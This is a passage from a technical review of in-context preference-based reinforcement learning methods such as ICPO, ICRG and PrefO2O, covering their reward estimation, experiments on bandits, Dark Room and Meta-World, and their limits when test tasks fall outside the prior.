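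The third step comes from *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026). Two more transformers estimate the expected return from a state and the expected return after taking a particular action in that state. The second estimate minus the first is the action's advantage over the behaviour in the data, and the action's weight is exp(advantage/η). With η = 1, an action with an advantage of 1 gets 2.7 times the weight of an action with an advantage of 0.

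The formula in the first step resembles the usual Bradley–Terry fit, except that D already contains the label R has to predict. If 88 of 100 labels favour the courier's shortcut over the road, the usual fit gives a gap of 2 between them. R can instead rank the shortcut higher in the 88 contexts that favour it and the road higher in the other 12. It then matches every label, and the loss keeps falling as the gaps grow.

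Even with unlimited data, the size of the estimated rewards therefore depends on when training stops and on the limits of the network, not on how often mistakes occur. This matters in the third step, where doubling every reward would raise the weight from 2.7 to 7.4. Dong and colleagues say any reward that preserves the order of the labelled trajectories is enough for their purposes, but order can be insufficient when outcomes involve chance, as in Knox and colleagues' gamble.

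### The experiments

The team used three kinds of task. In the bandit tasks, the learner chooses repeatedly among 20 options. In Dark Room, it looks for a hidden goal on a 10 × 10 grid and earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends there. (According to one appendix, the episode ends at the goal, but an example in another shows trajectories with 68 and 71 steps at the goal.) In the third, from the Meta-World benchmark, a simulated robot arm reaches for a target.

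| | Bandits | Dark Room | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining tasks | 100,000 | 80 goals | 45 targets |
| Test tasks | new draws from the same distribution | 20 other goals | 5 other targets |
| Labels in a context | 200 step labels | 100 step labels or 1 trajectory label | 150 step labels or 1 trajectory label |
| Pretraining labels, step form | 20 million | 8 million | 6.75 million |
| Pretraining labels, trajectory form | none | 400,000 | 225,000 |

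In the bandit tasks, ICPO found good options much faster than Double Thompson Sampling, a strong algorithm for learning from comparisons. The labels were noisy because a typical pair of options differs by only about 0.45 in expected reward, so the better one wins just 61% of the time. But ten numbers determine the rewards of all 20 options, and a model can learn how during pretraining. Double Thompson Sampling doesn't use this structure. It estimates each pair's preference probability separately, with only 200 labels for 190 pairs. Lee and colleagues found a similar advantage when learning from rewards, where their transformer nearly matched an algorithm that was given the structure in advance.

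In Dark Room with step labels, DPT did best, as expected, because it receives rewards. ICPO and DP²T matched it when the context came from a good policy. For scale, in Lee and colleagues' original experiment, DPT achieved a return of 61.5 on goals it hadn't trained on, given contexts with an average return of 1.1. ICPO did about as well as DP²T throughout, even though it used no optimal actions.

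On the robot arm with step labels, ICPO beat both DP²T and DPT. Dong and colleagues suggest this is because optimal actions are less informative in continuous tasks. With a single trajectory label, performance was lower, but ICRG still beat DP²T and improved on the policies that produced the context when those were poor or middling. Both also did considerably better than a standard algorithm trained from scratch on each test task for 1,000 episodes.

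Pretraining requires a large number of labels. The trajectory version used 5,000 comparisons for each pretraining task, close to the 5,500 that Christiano and colleagues collected for each Atari game. Dong and colleagues describe this as spreading a comparable budget over many tasks, which saves labels only if enough new tasks follow.

They suggested using language models as cheap labellers and tried several on pairs of Dark Room trajectories. Four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters did poorly because they miscounted the steps at the goal. GPT-4.1, which could run code, labelled all 100 pairs correctly. But the prompt gave the goal's position, so this tested counting rather than judgement. They also didn't train a policy on the labels.

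### How experience replaces data

One label can be enough to identify a task when the learner already knows what tasks to expect. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with five cells. The goal was at the left end in half of the pretraining tasks and at the right end in the other half, and each step at the goal earned a reward of 1. The labeller compares a trajectory that spends three steps at the left end with one that spends three steps at the right end.

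If the goal is on the left, the left and right trajectories have returns of 3 and 0, and the labeller prefers the left one 95.3% of the time, compared with 4.7% if the goal is on the right. The learner starts with equal probability on both goals, so one label in favour of the left trajectory raises the probability of the left goal to 95.3%, and a second raises it to 99.8%.

The same label gives very little information about an arbitrary reward. The reward might be in the cell next to the left end, which only the left trajectory crosses. The middle cell could even give a reward of 100 per step, and then the agent should stay there. Both trajectories pass through the middle cell once, so its reward cancels in the comparison, and even unlimited labels on this pair would not reveal it.

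The comparison contains the same information in both cases, but the learner's prior differs. The prior is the probability the learner gives each possible task before it sees any labels. It can even determine the constant added to the reward at each step, which comparisons of equal-length clips can't reveal. For example, a learner pretrained only on tasks that subtract 1 per step will rule out a reward that adds 1 per step.

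Lee and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a transformer trained to predict optimal actions uses a prior in this way. It behaves as if it picked a task at random, according to each task's probability given the context, and then followed that task's optimal policy. In the corridor, it would go left 95.3% of the time. The proof assumes that the network fits its pretraining data perfectly and that whoever chose the actions in the context knew nothing about the task beyond what the context had revealed so far. The argument extends naturally to DP²T, but not to ICPO or ICRG, which don't train on optimal actions.

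### How much the labels contributed

The assumption about how the actions were chosen does not hold in Dong and colleagues' data, because their Dark Room trajectories came from policies that followed the optimal policy part of the time. A trajectory that spends 70 of its 100 steps in one cell reveals the goal even without a preference label.

If the network in the trajectory version finds the goal reliably, it must get most of its information from the trajectories themselves rather than the label. Picking one goal out of 100 takes about 6.6 bits, and a binary label provides at most one. Step labels could provide more in total. When the labeller compares a step towards the goal with a step away from it, the return gap is 2 and each label provides up to 0.47 bits, so 100 labels could in principle provide several times the information needed to identify the goal.

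The robot-arm results raise a further doubt because, according to the paper's appendix, the agent observes the target's position. If so, the network could learn to move the hand to the target and ignore the comparisons. *Meta-World* (2019), which introduced the benchmark, hides the goal in this kind of test so that the agent has to find it by trial and error. *Meta-World+* (2025) states that the goal's coordinates are set to zero. The appendix may be wrong, but the earlier paper on learning from suboptimal data also lists the target's coordinates among the observations.

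A simple test would be to reverse the labels in the context and leave everything else unchanged. If the agent behaves the same way, it isn't using the labels. Dong and colleagues don't report such a test.

They also didn't vary the noise or add careless mistakes. They say their methods don't assume any particular source of preferences, but every label in the experiments followed the Bradley–Terry model. The results therefore don't show how well the methods would work on human labels that don't follow it.

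### When the real task is not in the prior

Suppose the real goal is at the end of a side passage off the corridor. Both trajectories now return 0, so the labeller picks one at random. Either choice makes the learner 95.3% sure of a wrong goal.

More labels make this worse. Each label for the left trajectory multiplies the odds of the left goal by e³, and each label for the right divides them by the same factor. If 54 of 100 random labels favour the left, the odds of the left goal reach e²⁴, or about 26 billion to 1. Fitting an ordinary reward to the same labels would give a gap of only 0.16, correctly indicating that neither end is much better. The learner becomes certain because its prior contains no task in which the two ends are equally good.

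Lee and colleagues' guarantee weakens in the same way. Their bound on the reward lost while learning is proportional to the largest ratio of any task's frequency in testing to its frequency in pretraining. A task that makes up 10% of testing but 0.1% of pretraining multiplies the bound by at least 100. If a test task never appeared in pretraining, the bound is infinite.

Strictly, this includes the 20 Dark Room goals that neither team used in pretraining. The networks can still reach such goals by generalising from nearby ones, but the theorem doesn't cover this generalisation. Dong and colleagues assume that new tasks come from the same distribution as the pretraining tasks, and their robot-arm tests changed only the target's position.

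Learning a new kind of task is much harder. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a learner called MetaBFM, which uses rewards rather than comparisons, on 45 Meta-World tasks. It did about as well as a standard method on those tasks but failed on the benchmark's five held-out manipulation tasks. It could still reach hidden targets in all 50 environments when the targets were chosen from places it had visited while exploring. Replacing the rewards with comparisons would give such a learner less information about an unfamiliar task.

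### Transferring preferences without new labels

In *PrefO2O*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rely even more on experience, because their method uses no labels from the new task. They collected 100 human comparisons for each of a few source tasks, usually three, and used them to train a reward model and a network that represents each pair of trajectories by the difference between them.

In the new task, the method matches each unlabelled pair of trajectories with similar pairs from the source tasks and combines their labels to estimate which trajectory is better. It gives an estimate less weight when those labels conflict or when the pair is unlike any in the source tasks. It uses these estimates to update the reward model while an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy. Unlike Dong and colleagues' transformer, the method therefore changes its weights and trains by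 interacting with the new task.

In simulation, PrefO2O did as well as or better than learners trained on labels from the new task's true reward. On a real robot arm, it stacked cubes in 7 of 10 trials and moved an object into a container in 6 of 10. PEARL, an earlier method that matches trajectories directly, succeeded in 2 stacking trials and 1 container trial. Because the source labels came from people, these results are better evidence about human preferences than Dong and colleagues' experiments, though the annotators were students and staff who already knew about robotic manipulation.

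A general idea of good movement seems to carry over to the new task. The pairs' positions in the learned representation correlated with whether the robot approached the relevant object, took a direct path and moved smoothly. This helps when a new task rewards the same qualities, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that preferences based on qualities absent from the source tasks remain an open problem. The method also cannot learn which of two goals a person has in mind. If a drawer is half open, the source labels and the robot's observations are the same whether the user wants it open or shut. A single comparison from the new task could show which the user wants.

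*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by starting from a description of the task. A language model uses the description and the environment's code to write several candidate reward functions. People then compare videos of the resulting behaviour, and their preferences guide the next round.
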